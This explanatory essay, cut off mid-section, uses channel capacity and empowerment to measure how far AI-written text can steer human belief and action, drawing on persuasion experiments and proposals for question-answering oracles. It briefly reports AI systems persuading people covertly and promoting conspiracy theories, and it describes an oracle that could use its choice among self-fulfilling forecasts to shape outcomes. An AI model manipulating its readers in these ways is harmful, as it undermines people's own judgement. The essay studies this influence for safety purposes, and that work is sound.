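# What randomized AI persuasion and advice experiments reveal about how far text can steer human action

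## Text as a channel from an AI to human action

In AI persuasion and advice experiments, researchers give people text from an AI system, or let them chat with one, and then measure what those people believe or do. The results help show how much an AI that can only write can determine what its readers do through its choice of words. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to measure this influence. The text is the input to a communication channel, and the reader's later belief or action is the outcome. The channel's capacity, in bits, measures how far the choice of text can determine that outcome. If the capacity is zero, the reader would behave the same way whatever the AI wrote. With a capacity of one bit, the AI could reliably determine which of two equally likely actions the reader takes. Persuasion researchers report percentages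 and points on rating scales rather than bits, so calculating a capacity for any of their experiments requires further assumptions.

### Systems that only give information

The size of this channel matters to an old proposal in AI safety to build systems that only answer questions, often called oracles. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for one in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a system to estimate how probable statements are, without ever rewarding it for what happens after people read its estimates, and they prove that under certain assumptions this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their guarantee concerns goals that might arise inside the predictor, and does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement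 of the same research programme, even a system without goals affects the world, because its answers inform users' decisions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, go further and class a question-answering model that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are text, with less "action-bandwidth" than other agents. Channel capacity is one way to measure that bandwidth where the text reaches a person.

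An AI can influence what people do even if it gives only accurate answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money and effort go into the company. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, the resulting pessimism makes the chance 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the resulting confidence makes it 0.9. Either answer is correct once people have read it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Heitzig does not want to remove the influence, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what they learn. The danger is that the oracle can choose among several correct answers, so Heitzig proposes a fixed rule that selects one set of probabilities for it to report. A capacity measures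 how much a system with that freedom to choose could gain from it.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. For an outcome Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The entropy of a reader's decision whether to sign a petition is 1 bit if signing and not signing are equally likely, 0.811 bits if the probability of signing is 0.75, and zero if the reader is certain to sign.

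A channel is a table of probabilities p(y|x), with one row for each text x that the AI might send and one column for each outcome y. Knowing the text usually removes some of the uncertainty about the outcome. What remains, averaged over the texts in the proportions in which the AI sends them, is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). The part that knowledge of the text removes is the mutual information:

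I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information depends on the mix of texts as well as on the reader. An AI that sends everyone the same message conveys no information through its readers' behaviour, however obedient they are, because there is no choice of text for the behaviour to reflect. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best possible mix:

C = max I(X;Y), over all mixes p(x).

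Take an AI that can send one of two instructions, "do it" or "don't", to a reader who follows either instruction equally often.

| How often the reader follows the instruction | Uncertainty left once the instruction is known | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 75% | 0.811 bits | 0.189 bits |
| 50% (at random) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The best mix sends each instruction half the time, which makes the two outcomes equally likely and H(Y) equal to 1 bit. The capacity is therefore 1 bit minus the figure in the middle column. If the AI instead sent "do it" nine times in ten to the 75% reader, that reader would do it 70% of the time, the entropy of the outcome would be 0.881 bits, and the mutual information would drop to 0.070 bits.

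Capacity is not proportional to compliance. If a reader complies 75% of the time, halfway between random and perfect compliance, the channel carries less than a fifth of a bit. Capacity also ignores the direction of the response. It is a full bit whether the reader always follows the text's recommendation or always does the opposite, since an AI that knew the habit could reverse its advice. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that rewiring an interface so that every goal produces the wrong outcome leaves the mutual information between goals and outcomes unchanged. A high capacity therefore shows that outcomes depend on the text, but not whether anyone gets the outcome they wanted.

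The same formula applies to the founder's oracle, although Heitzig does not compute a capacity. Suppose the oracle can announce 0.1 or 0.9. The startup then succeeds nine times in ten after the high forecast and fails nine times in ten after the low one, so the outcome matches the announcement 90% of the time. The capacity is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The oracle could therefore have more than half a bit of influence over whether the company survives, even if it never gave an incorrect probability.

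### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied channel capacity to agents. They took an agent's possible actions as the input and its later sensor readings as the outcome, and gave the name empowerment to the capacity of the channel between them:

E = max I(A;S), over all mixes p(a),

where A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses some number of steps afterwards. They wanted a general measure of how many real options an animal or a robot has, without first having to say what it wants.

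When each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. If a reader would carry out any one of eight errands on request and report which one they did, a text-only AI would have 3 bits of empowerment. Rewording the requests would add nothing, because actions with the same result count as one.

Empowerment is the maximum information an agent's actions could carry about later states, whatever the agent actually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that agents generally don't follow the mix of actions that attains this maximum. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, show how large the difference can be by estimating "effective empowerment", the information that an agent's actual actions carry about later states. In a small grid game, removing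 the instruction to reason before each move lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 bits, even though the grid and its rules stayed the same.

The maximum is the more useful quantity for the safety question because a system's conduct can change with the next round of training or the next user's instructions. A system that never tries to persuade anyone has the same empowerment as a manipulative one with the same readers and the same range of possible texts, so empowerment cannot predict what a particular system will do.

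The definition also requires that the agent be able to observe the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, that control does not count towards your empowerment. Likewise, an AI gains empowerment through a reader only if it receives some trace of the reader's response, such as a reply, a click or a record of a donation. If an AI's message changes a vote and the AI never learns of it, the channel from text to vote has positive capacity, but the AI's empowerment through that vote is zero. In persuasion experiments, the researchers record the outcomes, so their data describe the channel from text to action. Treating that channel's capacity as the AI's empowerment assumes that the AI could also have observed those outcomes.

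Measurements on software also cannot replace measurements on people. Song and colleagues studied agents in games, on websites and in customer-service tasks, and they say their measure misses, among other things, indirect influence over the beliefs, decisions and actions of others.

### Why researchers must assign the text

Observing which texts people read and what they do next is not enough to measure how far the texts influenced them. Suppose that 1,000 people come across a petition and 500 of them already intend to sign it. Those 500 open an article in favour of the petition, the other 500 open an article about gardening, and everyone then does what they would have done anyway. Which article someone read perfectly predicts whether they signed, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the capacity of the channel from article to signature is zero, because swapping the articles would not have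 changed anyone's behaviour. The earlier intention caused both the reading and the signing.

Mutual information alone cannot expose the error because it is symmetric, so the text and the signature carry the same amount of information about each other. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity is causal because it presupposes complete control over the input. Salge and colleagues therefore build empowerment on the interventional probability p(y|x̂), where the hat marks an input that someone has set from outside rather than one that arose naturally. Observational data can stand in for this probability only when the analyst can rule out every common cause and any effect of the outcome on the input, which is seldom possible when people choose their own reading.

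With random assignment, the experimenter sets the text. If a coin flip decides which article each of the 1,000 people gets, about 250 of the committed signers land in each group, about half of each group signs, and the apparent influence disappears apart from chance differences. A randomized experiment thus estimates only the rows of the table p(outcome | text set by the experimenter) for the texts that the researchers chose to test.

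Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Some participants talked with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and clicked to sign.

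The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between the groups. For petition signing, it was 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. A rise from 20% to 30%, for example, is 10 percentage points but a 50% increase. The effect gives only the difference between two rows of the table, so converting it into bits also requires the share of the control group that signed.

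Every such estimate carries chance error, because different participants would have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers express this error with a confidence interval. In a charitable-giving experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with an AI persuader than with professional canvassers, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 9.5. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, but its upper end is more than three times its lower end, so the experiment provides much stronger evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

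Preregistration guards against a different error, that of measuring many things and presenting only whichever came out best. Researchers record their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before they collect the data. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments. The first had four behavioural outcomes and two attitude outcomes, enough that the team could have singled out a lucky result if they had been free to choose afterwards.

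### Where the evidence falls short of the full channel

Even a flawless experiment fills in only a small part of the table, most obviously because it tests few message variants, the distinct texts, prompts or strategies used as inputs. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, each a prompt that the AI followed while adapting its wording to the participant's replies. All eight increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. The narrow spread might mean that the choice of strategy matters little for this act. It might equally mean that eight strategies from the existing persuasion literature resemble one another more than they resemble the best untried text. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far more sensible ones than any experiment could sample.

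The outcomes measured are also coarse. Whether someone signs a petition is a yes-or-no outcome, so it can carry at most 1 bit of information, however many texts the researchers compare. It doesn't capture what the person tells a friend that evening or does about the cause a week later, even if the text shaped it.

Both of these shortages can only lower the calculated capacity. Adding a row to the table can raise the capacity but never reduce it, because the AI doesn't have to send the new text. Lumping different outcomes together can hide influence but not create it. So, apart from chance error, a capacity calculated from a few texts and a yes-or-no outcome is a lower bound, and the true capacity may be much higher.

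Short horizons, meaning short gaps between sending the text and measuring the outcome, are harder to deal with. In the petition experiments, participants decided whether to sign straight after a conversation that lasted seven minutes on average. Some effects fade within days, while others might grow as people act on a new belief or pass it on. A lower bound on how much text can change a person's behaviour in the next ten minutes therefore doesn't apply to their behaviour next month.

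## Turning a treatment effect into bits

The simplest persuasion experiment compares two texts and records a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether each reader supports a policy. The share of readers who say yes after each text is enough to convert the result into bits. The percentages below come from experiments or invented examples. The conversions into bits are new calculations, and each depends on the assumptions stated with it.

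### Two texts and a yes-or-no outcome

Let p be the average of the two rates and d the difference between them, so that the rates are p − d/2 and p + d/2. Let h(p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. If the AI sends each text half the time, the overall rate is p and the mutual information is

I = h(p) − ½[h(p − d/2) + h(p + d/2)].

On a graph, h is an arch that starts at zero, reaches 1 bit at 50% and returns to zero at 100%. The formula measures how far the top of the arch at p lies above the straight line between the points for the two texts. When the texts differ little, this height depends on the size of the difference and on how sharply the arch bends at p. The second derivative of h is −1/(p(1−p) ln 2), and a Taylor expansion around p then gives

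C ≈ d² / (8p(1−p) ln 2) bits.

The ln 2, about 0.693, is there because calculus is easier with natural logarithms, which measure information in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

An equal mix of the two texts is best only when the rates are symmetric around 50%, but the loss is tiny otherwise. With rates of 50% and 71%, the best mix uses the more persuasive text 50.8% of the time, and the capacity is 0.0336 bits with either mix.

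Those rates correspond to a real effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports that one openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point. The 50% baseline is an assumption. The table applies the exact formula to these two effects and to some invented rates.

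| Rate after each text | Difference | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 1 pp | 0.00007 bits |
| 1% and 2% | 1 pp | 0.0012 bits |
| 50% and 60% | 10 pp | 0.0073 bits |
| 40% and 60% | 20 pp | 0.029 bits |
| 50% and 71% | 21 pp | 0.034 bits |
| 29% and 71% | 42 pp | 0.131 bits |

The formula squares the difference, so an effect 21 times larger carries more than 400 times as many bits. By this measure, percentages understate the gap between a strong persuader and a weak one.

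These rates also determine how well someone could guess, from a reader's answer, which of two equally likely texts the reader received. The best guess is right 60.5% of the time when the rates are 50% and 71%, but only 50.5% of the time, hardly better than chance, when they are 50% and 51%.

The number of bits also depends on the baseline rate. A rise from 1% to 2% carries about 17 times as much information as a rise from 50% to 51%, because p(1−p) is much smaller when few people say yes. If almost nobody donates without a persuasive message, each donation is strong evidence that the donor received one.

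### Rating scales

Many experiments measure attitudes on a scale, often from 0 to 100, and report the effect in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers differ from one another within a group. Suppose that the answers after each text follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, that both curves have the same spread, and that their centres lie s standard deviations apart. For small s, the capacity is about

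C ≈ s² / (8 ln 2) bits.

The result follows from a fact about noisy channels that Guo, Shamai and Verdú use in a larger proof in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*. When a signal is weak compared with normally distributed noise, the mutual information in nats is half the signal-to-noise ratio times the variance of the input. Here the noise is the variation among people who received the same text. If that noise has a variance of 1, the average answers for the two texts are −s/2 and +s/2. When each text is equally likely, the input variance is s²/4, so the mutual information is s²/8 nats.

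The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1−p)), so an effect of d is s = d/√(p(1−p)) standard deviations. Substituting this s into the rating-scale formula gives exactly the formula for yes-or-no outcomes.

Kalla's attitude effects were 0.36 standard deviations for the overt conversation and 0.034 for the covert persuasion, which convert to 0.023 and 0.0002 bits. The ratio is about 112 to 1, compared with over 400 to 1 when calculated from the percentages on the policy question. The gap between the same treatments therefore depends on the outcome measured, so a capacity is always specific to an outcome as well as to a set of texts.

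The approximation overstates the capacity when effects are large. For an effect of one standard deviation, it gives 0.18 bits, while the exact formula that Guo and colleagues quote for two equally likely inputs gives 0.16. At four standard deviations, the approximation gives 2.9 bits, even though a choice between two texts cannot carry more than 1 bit. Effects in persuasion experiments are usually far smaller, and at 0.36 standard deviations the error is below 2%.

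The formula can also fail when the two groups' answers have unequal spreads. If everyone who reads a neutral text answers 50, while a divisive text sends half its readers to 0 and half to 100, the average is 50 in both groups. The treatment effect is therefore zero, and the formula gives a capacity of zero. The true capacity is 1 bit, because anyone who sees a single answer can tell which text the reader received. Real texts are much less extreme, but an analyst who has only the averages will miss any influence that changes the spread of answers without changing their average.

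### Pushing in both directions

Capacity depends on how far apart the texts can drive the outcome, so the natural comparison is between the strongest available text for an action and the strongest one against it. Suppose that half of all readers support a policy after a neutral text, 60% after an argument for it and 40% after an argument against it. The two arguments are 20 points apart, twice the distance from the neutral text to either one. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the information, from 0.0073 bits to 0.029.

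If the best argument for the policy raises support by u points and the best argument against it lowers support by v points, the capacity is roughly proportional to (u + v)². Comparing just one of these arguments with a neutral text captures only u² or v².

Many studies make only that comparison, because they were designed to test whether AI persuades at all. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, generally measures persuasion as the difference in average opinion between people an AI tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Such studies, like the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, can supply a lower bound on capacity, but that bound may be about a quarter of the capacity the same AI would have if it could also argue the other side. If an opposite conversation lowered support from 50% to 29%, the 21-point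 effect would become a 42-point contrast, with a capacity of 0.131 bits.

The evidence is mixed on whether the opposite push works equally well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI substantially raised average belief when it argued for the theory and lowered it when it argued against it, so both halves of the contrast were large. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. A rule about what an AI may write can therefore reduce the capacity by removing one half of the contrast.

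In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, by contrast, an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated political views. It made people less confident but showed no sign of making them more confident. For that outcome v is positive and u is close to zero, so adding the opposite push gains almost nothing, and multiplying every one-sided estimate by four would be a mistake. The participants' starting points may explain part of the difference between the studies. Costello and colleagues chose theories that their participants were uncertain about, which left room for belief to move either way, whereas people who already hold a firm view have less room to become surer.

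### More than two texts

With a yes-or-no outcome, the capacity depends only on the highest and lowest rates, however many texts are tested. A text with a 50% rate gives the same chance of a yes as tossing a coin to choose between a 40% text and a 60% text, so adding it to those two doesn't increase the capacity. In the second petition experiment, all eight strategies increased signing, so the capacity would depend only on the signing rates for the control conversation and the most effective strategy.

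With three or more outcomes, the best mix is no longer obvious. This example uses three texts about a petition, with invented probabilities for what readers do next.

| Text | Signs the petition | Does nothing | Signs a rival petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Against | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Neutral | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published a method for such tables in the 1970s. It starts with an equal mix of all the texts and gradually gives more weight to those with the most distinctive outcomes.

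With each text sent a third of the time, the three outcomes are equally likely overall, at q(y) = 1/3 each. The next step is to measure how much each text's row differs from this average:

D(x) = Σ p(y|x) log₂[p(y|x)/q(y)].

The "for" text scores 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.333) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.333) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.333), or 0.428 bits. The "against" text has the same score by symmetry, and the neutral text scores 0.214 bits. The average score, weighted by how often the AI sends each text, is 0.357 bits, which is the mutual information for the current mix.

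The update multiplies each text's share by 2 to the power of its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The multiplier is 1.346 for each of the two persuasive texts and 1.160 for the neutral one, so the neutral text's share falls from 33.3% to 30.1%. The new shares change the average outcome, which changes all the scores, and the cycle repeats.

| Number of updates | Share of each persuasive text | Share of neutral text | Mutual information |
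|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.357 bits |
| 1 | 34.9% | 30.1% | 0.363 bits |
| 2 | 36.2% | 27.6% | 0.367 bits |
| 10 | 40.9% | 18.3% | 0.377 bits |
| Limit | 42.9% | 14.1% | 0.378 bits |

The capacity is therefore 0.378 bits. Dropping the neutral text would give 0.365 bits, which is better than an equal mix of all three texts but worse than sending the neutral text one time in seven. Occasional use of the neutral text helps because it is the only one that usually leads people to do nothing, which counts as a separate outcome in this example.

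At the limit, all three texts have the same score, 0.378 bits. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) gives the general condition that, in a best mix, every text in use has a score equal to the capacity and no unused text has a higher one. The scores also help determine when it is safe to stop, because the capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the highest current score. In the example, that range is 0.363 to 0.417 bits after one update and 0.377 to 0.386 bits after ten.

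The starting mix must include every text because, as Salge and colleagues note, the updates cannot make a share of zero positive. They usually converge quickly. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially until it reaches any small fixed tolerance, whereas older results guaranteed only that it would shrink in proportion to one over the number of updates. Even a table with thousands of texts would be easy to process. Filling in the rows takes far more work, since each one requires a group of people who read that text.

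Whatever values the table contains, the number of texts and the number of outcome categories each limit how many bits an experiment can demonstrate. The limit is log₂ k bits for k texts and log₂ m bits for m outcome categories, and the lower of the two applies. A 0-to-100 scale with 101 possible answers could in principle carry 6.7 bits, but an experiment with two texts can demonstrate at most 1 bit on it. Nine texts could carry up to 3.2 bits, but a yes-or-no outcome would limit them to 1 bit. To demonstrate a capacity of 10 bits, researchers would have to test at least 1,024 texts and distinguish at least 1,024 outcomes.

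### Chance differences that look like influence

So far the rates have been exact, but researchers only ever see samples. Suppose that two texts have exactly the same effect and that 500 people read each one. By luck, one group will almost always say yes slightly more often than the other. Mutual information ignores the direction of a difference, so luck in either direction looks like influence, and repeating the experiment doesn't make the errors cancel. The naive estimate treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and on average it is too high. For k texts, m outcome categories and N people in total, the excess is about

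(k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

as Bâ (2026) shows in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*. With two texts, two outcomes and 1,000 people, this comes to 0.0007 bits. That is ten times the 0.00007 bits that a real 1-point effect would carry, and the two become equal only at 10,000 people. An estimate inflated in this way is not a safe lower bound on anything.

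The excess grows with the number of categories. If an analyst treats each of the 101 answers on a 0-to-100 scale as a separate outcome, two texts and 1,000 people produce an average excess of 0.072 bits, more than twice the information in a 21-point effect. Grouping the answers into five categories cuts the excess to 0.003 bits but hides any influence within a category. The formula for normal curves requires estimating only the effect size, so its excess is 0.0007 bits, the same as for a yes-or-no outcome.

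Detailed outcomes such as written replies would need far too many categories. An analyst could instead train a program to guess from each reply which text the person had received, then calculate how much information the guesses contain about the text. *Estimating information in time-varying signals* (Cepeda-Humerez, Ruess and Tkačik, 2019) uses a similar method for signals in living cells. The guesses can't contain more information about the text than the replies do, so if the analyst tests the program on people whose replies it wasn't trained on, the result is again a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

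The simplest correction subtracts the expected excess from the naive estimate. Bâ tests it on a simulated insurance portfolio with three age groups and four levels of claim. The true information is 0.0097 nats, but with 100 drivers the naive estimate is too high by about 0.03 nats, roughly three times the true value. After the subtraction, the estimates centre on the true value. Bâ considers the correction negligible from about 500 observations onwards, but that threshold doesn't apply to weak persuasion, where the true information can be a tenth of the excess even with 1,000 people.

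Subtracting the correction works badly when the table has too many cells for the data. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of artificial neural networks, the correction sometimes exceeded the estimate and left values as low as −3.2 bits, although information cannot be negative. A slightly negative value in a small table is harmless and means that the data show no detectable influence, but a value far below zero means that the correction has failed.

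Another approach measures the excess directly. The analyst shuffles the labels that record which text each person read, which destroys any real connection between text and outcome, and then recalculates the information, so any that remains is due to chance. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of how brain activity responds to stimuli, averages the information from 100 such shuffles and subtracts it from the original estimate. This correction is most accurate when the true information is low, as it usually is in persuasion research, and underestimates the information when it is high.

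*A toolbox for the fast information analysis* found that subtracting the shuffled value severely underestimated the information in a simulation of brain recordings. Each stimulus produced a narrow range of responses, but shuffling spread all the responses across all the stimuli. This made the probabilities harder to estimate, so the shuffled value was larger than the excess it was meant to remove. The problem should be slight with a yes-or-no outcome and a modest treatment effect, because the shuffled table then looks much like the real one.

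Extrapolation relies on the excess shrinking as the sample grows. *Interpreting higher-order dependence in multimorbidity using cohort data* describes the procedure, which calculates the naive estimate on the full sample, a random half and a random quarter. It then fits a curve to the three values as a function of 1/N and extends the curve to infinite N. If the true rates are 50% and 71%, for example, the naive estimates would average about 0.0343 bits with 1,000 people, 0.0350 with 500 and 0.0365 with 250. Each halving of the sample doubles the excess, so the curve reaches the true value of 0.0336 bits at infinite N.

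*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) compared shuffling with extrapolation on simulated brain data. When the sample was large enough for the number of categories, both removed most of the excess, but shuffling tended to leave the estimate slightly too low and extrapolation slightly too high. The paper suggests calculating both and treating the results as approximate bounds. The shuffled estimate is the more cautious choice for a claim about the least a channel can carry.

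None of these corrections removes random error. With 1,000 people and a true effect of 1 point, corrected estimates would centre on the right value but typically miss it by about 0.001 bits, about 14 times the value. Bâ relates the naive estimate to the chi-square test, a standard significance test, which lets researchers calculate how large an estimate must be to count as evidence. With two texts, two outcomes and 1,000 people, any naive estimate below about 0.0028 bits, which corresponds to a difference of about 6 points, is compatible with no influence at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference near 50%, researchers would need roughly 78,000 people.

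For large effects, the uncertainty in the estimate matters more than the excess. If 1,000 people in two equal groups produced rates of 50% and 71%, the excess of 0.0007 bits would hardly matter. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 15 to 27 points, or from 0.017 to 0.057 bits with the baseline held at 50%. Because the conversion squares the difference, the upper end of the interval is less than twice the lower end in points but more than three times the lower end in bits.

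Searching for the best mix also biases the estimate upward, because the search favours whichever texts happened to do well. Suppose eight texts all have a true rate of 50% and 125 people read each. The highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 13 points, which would look like a capacity of 0.012 bits. The standard correction for eight texts and 1,000 people removes only 0.005 bits of that, since it assumes the mix was chosen in advance. Researchers can avoid this error by using half the participants to pick the two most different texts and the other half to measure the gap.

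## Upper limits on the channel, and what a count of bits leaves out

The largest effect converted to bits so far, a 21-point shift in opinion after one openly persuasive conversation, comes to 0.034 bits. In principle a conversation could carry thousands of bits before reaching the upper limit set by either the AI's words or the reader's speed of action.

### How much the text can hold

By the data processing inequality, a reader's actions cannot carry more information about the AI's text than the text itself contains. Information can be lost between text and belief, or between belief and action, but not added. The entropy of the text is therefore an upper limit on the capacity, however long afterwards someone measures the reader's behaviour. The limit also holds for an AI that adapts to the reader's replies, because its strategy can affect the reader only through the text it produces.

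If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would hold log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. English holds much less because it is predictable. Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and estimated an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter, according to *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026). Six replies of 294 words each, typical of the conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, total 1,764 words, or about 10,000 characters including spaces. At Shannon's rates, they hold 6,000 to 10,000 bits.

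The upper figure is on the high side for ordinary prose. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated Shannon's guessing game with language models instead of people. The more of a web page the models had already seen, the better they predicted the next character, and they were still improving after about 10,000 characters. But unusual text can hold more. A message of 1,764 words picked at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would hold more than 23,000 bits, so the limit of 10,000 bits applies only to an AI that has to write normal English.

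A chat model answering a fixed prompt uses only part of this capacity. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible options a model effectively has for each token, a word or piece of a word. Alignment training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, typically cut that number by a factor of two to five. In one set of models that wrote stories, it fell from 4.05 to 2.17. Over the roughly 2,100 tokens in six replies, that would be a drop from about 4,200 bits to 2,300. But these figures measure only the variety that arises by chance while the prompt stays the same. A new prompt can elicit replies that the old one almost never would, so alignment training doesn't lower the capacity to 2,300 bits.

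### How much the reader can do

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this rate is the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. Ten such decisions are enough to select one of 1,024 possible actions.

The main example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute. That is 10 characters a second at about 1 bit each, or about 10 bits per second. Only differences that matter to the task count. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that pressing a different key adds information, but pressing the same key harder does not. Tasks that don't require quick fingers give similar rates. One champion studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, at 11.8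 bits per second.

At 10 bits per second, a reader could express 8,400 bits during a typical 14-minute conversation. This is a rough figure because the rates that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits per second in simple reaction tests to 50 for recognising objects. The rate also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech analysed by its sounds, but 13 for speech analysed by its words. Few people type as fast as the expert typist, and at the average of 51 words a minute given by The New York Times (2024), the total would fall to about 3,600 bits.

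Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in the same article that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He and Pruszynski later published a critique, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). The objection matters little for a text channel, because these unconscious signals hardly depend on what a person reads. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the low estimate convincing. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that the limit was roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation.

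Unlike the text limit, this limit grows with the length of time considered. Over the next 16 waking hours, the same reader could express 576,000 bits, but at most about 10,000 of them could be information about the AI's six replies.

| One conversation | Bits |
|---|---|
| AI's six replies, at 1 bit per character | about 10,000 |
| Reader acting at 10 bits per second for 14 minutes | 8,400 |
| Reader typing at average speed for 14 minutes | about 3,600 |
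| One yes-or-no answer | at most 1 |
| A shift from 50% to 71% in that answer | 0.034 |

### The cooperative reader

Most of the gap between the top and bottom figures in this table comes from what researchers record. Recording only a yes-or-no answer reduces the figure by a factor of several thousand, and readers' limited response accounts for the remaining factor of about 30.

Someone who is willing to follow instructions can pass on much more. Suppose an AI gives a reader a random 32-character password to type, drawn from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a keyboard. Each character holds 6.55 bits, for a total of 210. If the reader mistypes one character in a hundred, and every wrong character is equally likely, the capacity is still 205 bits. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down sharply on random characters, but even at one character a second the task takes 32 seconds.

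Many everyday instructions can also carry information from text into action. A pack of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so a reader who lays out the cards in a specified order carries out about 226 bits of instruction. The full order would fit in one 294-word reply. A recipe that specifies eight ingredients out of 200, each in one of ten amounts, determines about 72 bits of what the cook does. Adding 20 steps, each chosen freely from 50 kitchen operations, brings the total to about 185 bits.

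Readers don't need to know what the password opens, and not all of them have to comply. If one reader in ten typed it and the rest openly refused, the average capacity would be a tenth of 210 bits, or 21 bits per reader. This is about 600 times the capacity of the persuasive conversation.

Persuasion experiments measure only how far text can move people on a question where they already have a view. People's answers depend largely on upbringing, experience and political loyalties, which the AI did not choose and which count as noise in the calculation. A person copying a password has no preference among passwords that could compete with the text. People who ask for advice fall between the two, since they want an answer but may already lean towards one.

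### Bits and stakes

A yes-or-no decision has a limit of 1 bit, whether it is about lunch or a missile launch. Empowerment also leaves out such differences by design. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would apply equally to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium.

Ranking influences by bits can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose one text raises the chance that someone orders soup from 50% to 71%, and another raises the chance that an officer launches a missile from one in a million to one in a thousand. The choice of whether to show the text has a capacity of 0.034 bits in the first case and about 0.0005 bits in the second. By this measure, the influence on the soup order is more than 60 times as large, even though the second text makes a catastrophe a thousand times more likely.

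The number of bits also doesn't measure how much activity follows a message. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when both people already share a language, a history and a situation, because the speaker only has to indicate which part of that background applies. A commander who says "go" to a prepared army conveys at most 1 bit about whether to go or stay, but thousands of people may then spend weeks carrying out a detailed plan.

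### Small effects on many readers

A very weak influence on individuals can give considerable control over a total. Suppose that 10,000 people decide independently whether to support a policy, and that 50% say yes after one text and 51% after another. Each person's answer carries only 0.00007 bits. The number of supporters averages 5,000 after the first text and 5,100 after the second. Chance makes it vary around these averages with a standard deviation of

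√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50.

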